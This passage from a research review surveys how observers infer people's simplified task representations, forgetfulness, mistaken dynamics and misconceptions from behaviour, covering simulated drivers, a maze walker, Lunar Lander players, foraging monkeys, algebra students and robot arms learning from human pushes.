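This follows from how the simulated drivers choose their construals. A driver who overlooks a parked car in the way ends the trip at about −100 instead of about 100, so noticing it is worth nearly 200 points. The strongest bias in the test, −50, can't outweigh that, so all 1,000 drivers almost always notice such a car. A parked car far from any sensible route doesn't affect the driving, noticed or not. The bias becomes visible only in intermediate cases, for example when a driver might occasionally slip into a parked car. Overlooking a cone loses a driver only about ten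 points, so a moderate bias is enough to make a driver run into one.

The biases that are hardest to recover are the ones that would be most useful for an assistant to know. Failing to recover them does little harm in the simulation, because a bias that never changes the driving can't cause a crash. Real drivers sometimes hit parked cars they failed to notice, but the simulated drivers almost never do.

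### Whether a taste for ice explains the driving equally well

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a reward for driving on ice could explain behavior that was actually caused by inattention to ice. They simulated 100 trips in one scene by a driver who tends to ignore ice (λ_ice = −10) and to notice cones (λ_cone = 10), then fitted several versions of inverse reinforcement learning to the trips. They gave every version the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. In the most flexible version, they also fitted a bonus for driving on ice between cones, the discount factor and two kinds of random error.

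The original driver visited the two ice patches between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting substitute mostly visited the first and avoided the second. Attention-aware inverse planning necessarily fitted better, because it was the model that had produced the trips. Banerjee and colleagues included it to show the best fit anyone could expect.

Some other reward function could still reproduce the driving. An observer who could assign a separate reward to every move in every square could match how often the driver makes each move by rewarding those moves. But that reward function would describe only this scene and would be no use for another with the ice in different places. Banerjee and colleagues also picked this scene because the substitute fails there, so it doesn't show how often the substitute fails in general.

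### From a grid to recorded traffic

On a grid, the observer can calculate the best plan for every construal. Real traffic is too complicated for that, so Banerjee and colleagues use a neural network already trained to drive in the GPUDrive simulator. They imitate a driver who has overlooked a vehicle by hiding that vehicle from the network. In one highway scene, the network drives almost as well with only the vehicle ahead visible as with all of them visible. When only a vehicle behind is visible, it heads straight for its destination and crashes.

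They chose ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in which the driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. The network drove that driver's car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The three biases now concerned a vehicle's position and movement, such as how far it is from being straight ahead of the driver and whether it is approaching.

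The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different biases. Each made 80 nine-second trips, eight in every scene, for a total of 12 minutes of driving. The observer recovered the biases well. In a separate check that varied the driving time from 1.5 to 75 minutes, its estimates stopped improving at about 12 minutes. That figure is probably optimistic for real drivers, who don't face the same nine seconds of traffic eight times and whose rewards nobody knows exactly.

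Every construal in this test contained exactly one vehicle, which kept the computation manageable. The ten scenes had 166 construals in total, and evaluating each with 40 simulated trips took an hour on one graphics processor. If every scene had 16 vehicles, evaluating every pair of vehicles at the same speed would take about seven hours. If drivers could have any subset of the 16 in mind, there would be about 655,000 construals, and evaluating them would take more than five months, although Banerjee and colleagues say that better software could speed this up considerably.

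The restriction also means that the theory's preference for simplicity has no effect, since all construals contain one vehicle and are equally complex. The test therefore covers which vehicle a driver attends to, but not how many. The observer's list leaves out the construal of a driver who merges while watching both the car ahead and the car alongside.

### A walker who forgets

People can also act on a poor picture of a task because they have forgotten part of it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, study a simulated walker in a T-shaped maze. The walker starts in a corridor, can look at an object in a room at the bottom, and then has to go to the arm of the T that holds a matching object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a fixed probability θ of disappearing. The walker uses its remaining memories to work out where the goal might be.

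The walker knows all the rules of the maze, so it has gaps in its beliefs rather than a simplified construal. It also plans around its own forgetfulness, so its behaviour changes visibly with θ. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes to the right arm. At a θ of 0.4, it stays to look at the object several times. At 0.7, it may set off, forget and go back to check. At 1, it picks an arm at random without looking.

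The observer tracks many guesses about θ and, for each one, many guesses about what the walker currently remembers. Whenever the walker moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was probable. This method, called *nested particle filtering*, updates the estimate while the walker is still moving.

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 values of θ from 0 to 1, with five runs for each. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimate was 0.0087. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer at first couldn't tell it from 0.6, because walkers with either value often act alike. The observer knew how memories disappear and chose from the same 11 values that the researchers used. Its error would probably have been larger without these advantages. The published errors are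 only for θ, so they don't show how accurately the observer tracked what the walker remembered at a given moment.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It could stay silent, remind the walker of something it had seen or, for a larger penalty, suggest a move. It learned to leave walkers with good memories mostly alone and to give moderately forgetful ones more reminders. It suggested moves to the most forgetful walkers at the critical moment, because they would forget a reminder almost at once. The policy is sensible, but the simulated walkers always believed reminders and accepted suggested moves whenever they were unsure enough. A person who found the reminders annoying might react differently.

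### When the representation changes during a task

The walker's memories change from step to step, but the simulated walkers in Rane and colleagues' work and the simulated drivers in Banerjee and colleagues' work keep a single construal for a whole trip. Banerjee and colleagues list this as a limitation. A driver who skids on ice she had overlooked will probably watch for the next patch, and in both main accounts of the maze experiments, people can add things to a construal while they plan.

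Suppose a driver crosses two ice patches and then avoids two. As before, drivers who overlook ice cross a patch 90% of the time, and those who notice it cross 10% of the time. An observer who starts out undecided and assumes that the driver's construal is fixed will still think there is a 50% probability that she notices ice. If the observer instead allows a 10% chance that her construal changes between one patch and the next, it ends up 91% sure that she now notices ice. Her behaviour is also nearly five times as probable under this second model.

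Several papers from 2026 infer something that changes over time, but none of them infers a changing construal from choices.

- *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) detects switches during a demonstration in what the demonstrator wants.
- *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026) comes closer, since it estimates individual drivers' attention strategies and when they are distracted. Being distracted is more general than leaving a particular object out of a plan, though.
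- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows people to attend to features differently in two sets of demonstrations. The robot already knows which demonstrations belong to which set, so it doesn't have to detect the change.
- *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) has a robot track which objects a person knows about. It works out what the person could have seen from their position and the direction of their gaze, and fills in a likely path for the times when the person was out of sight.
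- *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers changing beliefs from what people observe and do, and points out that the true beliefs are often unavailable for comparison.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning rewards from imperfect people, including the work of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy is fixed over time.

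An observer that allows for switches in representation also needs some idea of when to expect them, or it could explain any odd sequence of actions by adding another switch. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) proposes that people look for a new representation when solving a problem with their current concepts takes too much effort. If so, a switch should be more likely after a long period without progress. Someone stuck on the candle puzzle, for instance, would be more likely to reconsider the box after several failed attempts than at the start. A simulation could test whether an observer with this expectation identifies switches more accurately.

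### If people simplify in some other way

Banerjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each generate the simulated behaviour with the same model they use to explain it. This is a useful first check, because a method that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work on people. It can also show which settings produce nearly the same behaviour, as it did for parked cars and for the two forgetful walkers. But it can't show how large the errors would be if people simplified the task differently than the model assumes.

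Suppose a real driver misses half of all ice patches, however dangerous they are, because he spends half his time looking at the radio. In a scene where noticing the ice is worth seven points after its cost, the observer infers a weight of −7, which fits perfectly. In the next scene, noticing it is worth 20 points. The observer now expects him to miss the ice about once in 440,000 trips, but he still misses it half the time. An assistant that relied on this estimate would stay silent in the second scene, where a warning matters more. Fitting both scenes together wouldn't help, because a weight that gives even odds in one scene gives near certainty in the other. Checking the joint fit would at least reveal that something is wrong with the model.

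The finding about parked cars would also reverse for this driver. If he overlooked half of the cars in his path, he would soon hit one, so a bias about dangerous objects would be the easiest to detect. Dangerous biases are therefore hard to recover only if people nearly always notice what could hurt them. The more general point, that a bias is visible only where it changes what someone does, holds however people simplify.

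Rival accounts of human planning would also change the estimates. In the just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues, a driver who imagines a route across the ice should notice the ice and add it to her representation. She would seldom cross it without knowing it is there, so an observer using that model would look for another reason for crossing, such as being in a hurry. If attention spills over to neighbouring objects, as *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports, a driver might notice ice beside a parked car but miss a patch on its own. An observer who ignores this effect could attribute the driver's behaviour to a general bias about ice when it was due to the ice's position.

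The estimates of θ are similarly fragile. A careful person with a perfect memory may go back to check the object anyway, and the observer would mistake her for a forgetful one. Someone who forgets a lot without realising it would take one quick look, like the walker with perfect memory, and then often choose the wrong arm. No value of θ describes him, because every simulated walker plans for its own forgetfulness.

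Rane and colleagues' result about preferences is more robust. As in the earlier example with three mazes, the observer can be wrong about why the walker avoids notches and still infer the right preference, as long as it considers some explanation for the avoidance that is compatible with a preference for pink.

The ordinary observer's failures also don't depend on people choosing construals by any particular rule. One walker who misses notches, for whatever reason, is enough to show that an observer who ignores construals can be confidently wrong. The same applies to the driver example, where a reward for ice couldn't reproduce the driver's inattention. How often such mistakes happen does depend on the rule.

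Researchers could test the other results without recruiting participants, by generating behaviour with one model and interpreting it with another. For example, they could simulate just-in-time drivers and see what attention-aware inverse planning infers about them. Banerjee and colleagues ran one test of this kind, but in it inverse reinforcement learning had the wrong assumptions and their own method did not. They call validation on human behaviour an important next step. The Waymo recordings alone are not enough for that validation, because they show where the vehicles went but not what the drivers did with the controls, and nobody recorded what the drivers noticed.

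## Studies that recover people's beliefs about a task from their real actions

In a computer game, researchers can record every key press and tell the player what counts as success, but nobody knows the control inputs or goals of the drivers in the Waymo recordings. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used a game to estimate what players believed their controls did. They reasoned that a person who keeps failing may be acting sensibly given her beliefs about how the task works. Someone who hits a tennis ball into the net, for example, may have misjudged how the ball would fly. Psychologists have found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move, so mistakes of this kind should be common.

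### Fitting the rules in a player's head

A recording of the game shows what each key press did, but the observer wants to know what the player expected it to do. Reddy and colleagues therefore fix the reward function and treat the player's dynamics, T̃, as the unknown. For any candidate T̃, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)] over the next states s′ that T̃ predicts

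V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

V(s) is the value of being in state s for someone who chooses noisily, and the probability of an action is again proportional to exp(Q). When positions and speeds vary continuously, no one can solve these equations exactly. The method instead adjusts T̃ and Q together to minimise

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum is small when the recorded actions are probable. In the second sum, δ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q. This sum penalizes a Q that doesn't follow from T̃, and ρ sets the size of the penalty.

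The method can go badly wrong if the player only ever heads for one target, because it can explain every key press by supposing that she expected that key to take her straight there. With many targets this explanation fails, because she presses the same key on her way to several of them and it can't lead straight to them all.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated players in a grid of 49 squares. The players had the four direction keys mixed up, so a player might press "left" and go down. A full table of what a player expects has 9,604 numbers, one for each combination of square, key and next square. The estimates became more accurate as the researchers added targets. The researchers also tried assuming that a player expects each key to do what one of the four keys really does, which cuts the table to 784 numbers. This helped when a player had the keys mixed up in the same way everywhere,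 but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

Another simulated player steered a point that keeps moving once pushed, but acted as if it would stop whenever she let go of the key. The point swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The method correctly estimated that she assumed zero inertia. Her model of the task is a construal in Ho and colleagues' sense because it leaves out inertia. The method could find it because the researchers had made inertia a separate parameter that could be zero.

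### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues ran their test with real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between people.

Seven settings control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of settings and estimated which ones best explained the unassisted play. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the players' actions made more sense in a slower game than the real one. This fits the videos, in which Reddy and colleagues saw people play as though gravity were weaker than it was and often hit the ground.

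When the player presses a key, the assistant works out where the craft would go next in the slower game, then takes the action that brings the real craft closest to that position. It doesn't need to know where the player wants to land. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. They also switched between actions 84 times per minute instead of 18. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement that "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance.

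No one can directly observe a person's true internal model, so Reddy and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for the fitted one. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the assistance also slowed the craft by 30% on average, and a slower craft is probably easier for a beginner to land, whatever the beginner believes. To rule this out, the study would have needed a third condition in which an assistant slowed the craft without using the fitted model.

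The fitted speed has other possible explanations. A player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but reacts slowly will fire the engine late, just like one who expects a slow fall. A player who wrongly thinks fuel is limited, and saves it, will also fire late. The method can return a slow game as the best match for that player even if none of the fitted settings describes a belief about fuel.

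The study also does not show that the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. The assistant used a model fitted to the pooled play of earlier participants. When the researchers later fitted a model to each person's own play, they got the same result. Everyone may have misjudged the game in the same way, but slow reactions or a mistake in the assumed rewards would also have affected everyone.

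### What the known goal contributes

Reddy and colleagues' method could in principle estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics without knowing the rewards, but they report that this usually makes the problem too hard. For the simulated players who had mixed-up keys, inverse reinforcement learning that assumed the true dynamics failed to recover what the players wanted. It succeeded when the researchers first learned each player's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then used them to interpret new tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than random guessing but much worse than this two-stage approach. Rane and colleagues' joint observer also estimated both together, but it had far fewer possibilities to consider.

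In the lander study, the "known" reward function is an assumption about what players wanted. Players had good reason to share its large bonus for landing between the flags and its large penalty for crashing, but not necessarily its penalties for speed and tilt. If a player enjoyed diving fast, the method would wrongly attribute her dives to a belief that the craft falls slowly.

The two-stage approach also requires the person to keep the same picture of the task when her goal changes. This is plausible for someone's feel for gravity, but much less so for the construals in the maze experiments, where people tend to represent what is useful for their current goal. An observer might learn from Alice's trips to the post office that she ignores a certain passage. But she may ignore it only because it doesn't help her get there, and she might notice it on her way to the bakery.

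### Estimating beliefs and costs together

*Inverse rational control* estimates both what someone wants and what she believes. The method assumes that the actor knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about its parameters, and that she acts as well as she can given the parameters she believes. It also allows for things the actor can't see. She assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it with every clue, so the observer has to estimate her changing beliefs as well as the fixed parameters behind them.

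*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) develops the method for a foraging task that neuroscientists use with animals. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes. The colour on each box is an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside, and the animal has to press a button to find out. Pressing the button and walking between the boxes take effort. The observer uses a current guess about the animal's parameters to work out what it probably believed at each moment, then uses those beliefs to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps.

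A wrong belief and an unusual cost can have the same effect on behaviour. Suppose two monkeys have each just emptied a box. Food is worth 1 to them, and each presses the button again as soon as the probability of food exceeds the cost of a press. For simplicity, assume that once food appears, it stays until the monkey takes it.

| The monkey's numbers | Steps before pressing, uninformative colour | Steps before pressing, colour that halves the odds of food |
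|---|---|---|
| food returns with 20% probability per step, a press costs 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| food returns with 10% probability per step, a press costs 0.3 | 4 | 6 |

The observer can tell an optimistic monkey that dislikes pressing from a pessimistic one that doesn't mind it when the colour is discouraging, but not when it is uninformative.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal. In the real task, food appeared with a probability of 15% per step in one box and 10% in the other, but the animal assumed 20% and 15%. It also overestimated how quickly food disappears and how informative the colours are. From 5,000 steps of behaviour, the method recovered the animal's assumptions and costs fairly closely, along with its changing beliefs about each box. The remaining errors followed the pattern in the table. The fitted animal expected food to appear slightly more often and disappear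 less often than the original did, and a higher cost of pressing compensated for this. In simulation, the fitted animal behaved almost exactly like the original, so a fitted model can reproduce behaviour well and still be somewhat wrong about both beliefs and costs.

In this test, the observer saw everything the animal saw. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to continuous movement and to cases where the observer can't see everything the actor sees. In its task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on a virtual plain with no landmarks, and the actor has to steer to where it was and stop. The actor can judge how far it has gone only from the way the texture of the ground streams past. Since the observer can't know how noisy that clue is to the actor, the method averages over many versions of what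 the actor might have perceived. Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network to play well under any combination of assumed physics, noise and penalties, then searched for the combination that best explained a given actor's paths. When they tested the method on a simulated actor's paths to 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the true settings.

### Monkeys and people chasing fireflies

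Several studies have applied the idea of a mistaken internal model to real animals and people. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015) is an early study of monkeys using a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into movement. The researchers estimated how each monkey expected the interface to respond, and found that the difference between the expected and actual responses explained about 65% of the monkeys' movement errors.

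*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied inverse rational control to monkeys that steered with a joystick. According to the fitted model, when the controls behaved unexpectedly, a monkey changed how much it relied on what it saw. The model also indicated that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. The model fitted the animal's behaviour, but Wu and colleagues' simulation is a reason not to treat a good fit as confirmation of the inferred beliefs. A monkey may go for straight-ahead targets more readily because it values them more or because it thinks it is more likely to reach them.

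Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, gave the firefly task to 14 autistic people and 25 neurotypical people. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. The researchers fitted each person's assumptions about how strongly the joystick moves them, how noisy their movement and vision are, and how much effort it takes to move the stick, separately for moving forward and turning. The fitted models suggested that autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and minded the effort less. Both would help explain the paths. For example, a person who underestimates how far she has turned will keep turning.

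The two groups barely differed on any single number, and by little compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Chen, Noel and colleagues separated them better by using the weighted combination of numbers that best distinguished them. But with eight numbers and only 39 people, some combination would separate any two groups to some extent. A version from October 2026, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, again finds a lower cost of action in autistic participants and describes the sensory difference as a change in how they weight sensory evidence.

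The 2024 study checked that the fitted models reproduced people's paths. The researchers could easily add a direct test of the inferred beliefs by asking participants how far they thought they had turned, and checking whether those with the lowest inferred turning speeds gave the lowest answers.

Brain activity offers another possible check on the inferred beliefs. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) combines inverse rational control with an analysis of neural activity, and Pitkow describes a trial of this approach on an artificial neural network that had learned a version of the foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's changing beliefs from its behaviour, then found the activity inside the network that encoded them. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* reports that activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex contained information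 about what predicts a reward, such as how long the animal had waited, and helped to predict its next choice. The study didn't use inverse rational control, but it shows why recordings are useful when behaviour is ambiguous. Several quite different strategies could have led the monkeys to divide their time between boxes as they did, including leaving after too many presses without food.

All these studies estimate numbers inside a structure the researchers wrote down. Wu and colleagues point out that the method could also test for some mistakes about structure, such as a superstition that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. The researchers would have to think of the superstition first and include it among the candidates.

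### What students think the buttons do

A teacher who sees a student repeat the same odd step can often guess what the student has misunderstood. *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012) automates this kind of guess by applying inverse planning to a list of ways a student might think a task works. As in the lander study, the method assumes the goal is known.

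In one test, 25 people learned to fly a simulated spaceship with unlabelled buttons. Each button usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. Participants experimented with the buttons and, six times, planned a series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They also used menus under the buttons to say what they thought each one did. The model's best guess, based on the presses alone, matched these stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans.

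This is a much better check than those in the lander and firefly studies, because it compares the inferred belief with what the same person reported. It may overstate the method's accuracy a little, since choosing an answer from a menu could encourage people to plan by that answer. However, some of the errors come from plans that nobody could interpret. For example, if the ship has to move one square right and one square up, and a woman presses A and then B, she may think that A means right and B means up, or the reverse. The model then correctly divides the probability about evenly between the two. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a longer paper on the method, reports that human observers were about as accurate as the model.

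A better task would avoid the ambiguity. If the ship had to go two squares right and one up, the woman would reveal which button she thinks means right by pressing it twice. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, develops a way to calculate in advance how much a game will reveal about its players. In an experiment with a concept-learning game, the best designs gave up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

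Rafferty and colleagues also used data from a real educational game, in which 127 students from seven schools played a microbe that has to survive in different environments. On the level they analysed, the student buys mitochondria and chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy. The model inferred how many of each the student thought was best. On a test taken afterwards, students who were inferred to favour moderate numbers scored highest on average, which makes sense because the microbe needs some of both but wastes resources if it has too many. The result shows that the estimates are related to understanding, but not that they were right about any particular student's beliefs, because the test measured general ability.

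### Reading the steps of an equation

Suppose a student solves 2(x + 3) = 10 by writing 2x + 3 = 10, then 2x = 13, then x = 26. The right answer is 2. Checking only the answer would show that it is wrong, but the steps show three errors. The student multiplied only the first term in the bracket by 2, moved the 3 to the other side without changing its sign, and multiplied by 2 at the end instead of dividing.

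Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, infer these errors from a whole set of worked solutions. Using many equations matters because a single wrong sign could be a slip. Their model has six numbers for each learner. Three give the probability of avoiding each of the errors above, and a fourth indicates whether the learner tries to combine unlike terms, such as 3x and 4. The other two describe arithmetic accuracy and how consistently the learner picks steps that lead efficiently to a solution.

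They then tested whether the diagnosis was useful. Of 200 people recruited online, 164 completed three sessions. In the first, they solved 24 equations. In the second, a randomly chosen half received a video and exercises on their weakest skill according to the model, while the others received the same kind of lesson on a random skill. In the third, everyone solved another 24 equations.

| Participants | Result |
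|---|---|
| everyone | average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6 out of 24, with no reliable difference between targeted and random lessons |
| those with some strong and some weak skills, targeted lesson | 5.3 more equations correct |
| those with some strong and some weak skills, random lesson | 3.0 more equations correct |

Targeting could have made little difference for about half the participants, because 35% had already mastered every skill and 14% had mastered none, so almost any lesson would have suited them. The benefit for the other half is encouraging, but it depends on the level Rafferty and colleagues required for mastery. When they raised it from 0.85 to 0.9, the advantage shrank to 4.2 against 2.7 and was no longer statistically reliable.

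This experiment tests the diagnosis by acting on it, like the assistance in Lunar Lander. Its advantage is a comparison group that received the same kind of help without the diagnosis, so the extra effort of watching a video and practising can't explain the difference. *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (2020) also reports that the model's assessments agree with those of experienced teachers. But teachers also have to infer what a student was thinking, and they may share the model's mistakes.

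### Misconceptions that are not on the list

According to the 2020 paper, the main obstacle to using the method in a new subject is listing the possible misunderstandings. For fractions, the paper used an existing model of the rules students follow, including wrong ones, which reduced this work. But a student can always have a misunderstanding that nobody has listed.

For example, a student might think that 3x means a 3 followed by another digit, and conclude from 3x = 36 that x is 6. None of the six numbers in the algebra model describes this belief, so the model would have to attribute the answer to bad arithmetic or an erratic choice of steps. Rafferty and colleagues note that a low estimate for efficient planning can mean that a learner often gives up, or that the model doesn't fit the learner well. They therefore suggest that a tutor shouldn't simply assign such a learner a lesson on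 their lowest skill. The tutor could instead ask the learner to explain a step.

More recent work trains programs to recognise misconceptions from large collections of students' work, without a model of how each misconception leads to an answer. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a public competition to classify students' errors in mathematics, which attracted more than 1,850 teams and nearly 40,000 entries. Each program could make three ranked guesses, and scored 1 if the first was right, 1/2 if the second was, and 1/3 if the third was. The best programs averaged more than 0.94, so their first guess must have been right at least 88% of the time.

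Such a program can use patterns in students' work that researchers didn't think to put in a model. But it chooses from labels that people supplied, and its score measures only how often its choice matches the label a person chose. If no one had added a label for reading 3x as a two-digit number, a student who made that mistake would get the nearest available label.

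## Robot studies in which the machine lacks a feature the person uses

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk on a path that goes over a laptop, and the laptop's owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot has a feature for the mug's distance from the laptop, it can learn from the push to keep clear. Without that feature, it attributes the push to the features it does have. This is *misspecification*, in which the true explanation is missing from the set the observer considers, as with a student's unlisted misconception. Here the machine lacks a feature that the person uses, whereas Alice left out a door that the observer knew about.

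### How one push teaches the wrong lesson

Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example and describe the usual way of learning from a push. The robot gives each path a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

cost = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each f is the total of one feature along the path, and each weight w is how much the person minds that feature. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths:

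new w = old w − α × (f after the push − f before the push)

α is the learning rate. If the push lowers a feature, the robot infers that the person wanted less of it and raises the feature's weight.

Suppose the robot has only two features, the mug's height above the table and its closeness to the person, and α is 0.1. The push moves the mug off the laptop, but it also lifts the mug a little and takes it further from her.

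| Feature | Planned path | Path after the push | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| height above the table | 20 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| closeness to the person | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| closeness to the laptop (unknown to the robot) | 12 | 3 | – | – |

The robot now treats her as someone who cares more about keeping the mug away from her and less about its height. The next day, the laptop is on the far side of the desk. One route passes over it, with a height of 21 and a closeness to the person of 2. Another avoids it, with a height of 20 and a closeness of 5. The robot chooses the route with the lower weighted total. With the old weights, the totals would have been 21.4 and 21.0, so it would have avoided the laptop. With the new weights, they are 15.9 and 17.0, so it carries the mug over the laptop, which her push was meant to prevent.

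A robot that had the third feature, closeness to the laptop, with a starting weight of 0 would have raised that weight to 0.9. If the feature's value is 12 on the route over the laptop and 0 on the other route, their costs become 26.7 and 17.0, so the robot takes the other route.

### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can't list the features it lacks, but it can check whether the features it has make sense of a push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by looking for wasted effort. They assume that people prefer not to push harder than necessary. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then finds the weakest push that would have changed them in the same way. Its confidence that it understands the push is

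confidence = k / (2λ × (strength of actual push² − strength of weakest push²))

Here k is the number of joints that can move independently and λ sets how much people mind the effort.

Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the laptop's owner pushes with a strength of 5. She pushes mostly sideways, so a push of strength 2 directly away from her would have reduced the mug's closeness to her by the same amount. The confidence is 7 / (2 × (5² − 2²)), or about 0.17. If she had wanted the mug further from her, she would have pushed almost directly away from herself. The weakest push with the same effect on closeness might have had a strength of 4.8, which gives a confidence of about 1.8.

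To learn what counts as low confidence, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. They then calculated the confidence with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. The robot uses these results to estimate how likely its features are to explain a new push. The lower the estimate, the less it changes the weights. If it makes only a tenth of the full change, the weight for closeness to the person rises from 0.2 to 0.24 instead of 0.6. A robot could also ignore the push, or stop and ask what the person meant.

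Another 12 people then tested the method on a real arm, which carried a cup too high in some tasks and at the wrong angle in others. Participants first saw both the wrong movement and the right one, so the researchers knew which feature each push was about. When the robot lacked that feature, its behaviour was significantly closer to the intended behaviour with the confidence estimate than without it. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. In a survey, participants' ratings of the two methods differed reliably on questions about unwanted changes, but not on whether the robot understood how they wanted the task done. This is reasonable, because discarding a push the robot can't explain avoids a mistake but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

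### Why a poor fit is hard to interpret

A clumsy push can also waste effort. Someone who has never moved a seven-jointed arm may push at an odd angle, and the robot will calculate the same low confidence as it would if it lacked a feature. In another experiment, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm by hand through a whole movement while keeping a cup away from a laptop. The robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right explanation. The other two came too close to the laptop and lowered the confidence for the whole set to about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration.

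The robot and the person may also have different versions of a feature. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup immediately and then move it just above the surface. People's natural movements therefore looked like poor attempts, even though both versions of the feature could be called "distance to the table". The robot clearly identified the right feature only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

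A robot can also explain a person's movements well using the wrong feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was appropriately low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that they were avoiding it on purpose. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call this *feature confusion*. They expect it to be worse in robots with more flexible representations, which can fit almost any single movement.

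More data can help a robot tell clumsy pushes from pushes about a feature it lacks, because clumsy pushes tend to go wrong in different directions, while the others keep going wrong in the same way. Data from varied situations also separates features that happened to coincide, such as distance from the person and distance from the laptop. But Bobu and Peng point out that a robot learning during a task may receive only a few pushes.

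A third possibility they mention is that the robot has the right feature but has learned it badly. For example, it may have learned to avoid the laptop only where the laptop stood during training. When someone moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, none of the robot's features explains the push. If the robot responds by learning a second laptop feature, its list of features will grow every time someone rearranges the desk.

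Lourenço and colleagues test for this by calculating what the robot's features would have been if the same push had happened at the laptop's old position. In their simulated case, the robot has one feature for a laptop and another for a vase, but has no record of which is which. Near the laptop's new position, both features are zero before and after the push. At the old position, the push would have lowered the first feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the second at zero. The robot infers that the first feature belongs to the laptop and should move with it. If neither feature had explained the push at the old position, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one. The paper demonstrates the method on a single example, without a user study, and the method assumes that each push concerns only one feature.

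### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach the robot missing features through *feature traces*, an idea first described in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, she starts with the mug above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

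A neural network φ learns to assign a value of the feature to each position s. For any two positions in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. The model gives this the probability

P(s is higher than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training maximizes these probabilities and also pushes all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Comparing every pair of positions gets a lot of information out of each movement. In these experiments, an average trace had 31 positions, which gives 465 comparisons.

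The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and processes the original push again. In this version of the method, it updates only the feature that the push changed most. In the mug example, that feature is now closeness to the laptop, so its weight becomes 0.9 while the other two weights stay at 1.0 and 0.2.

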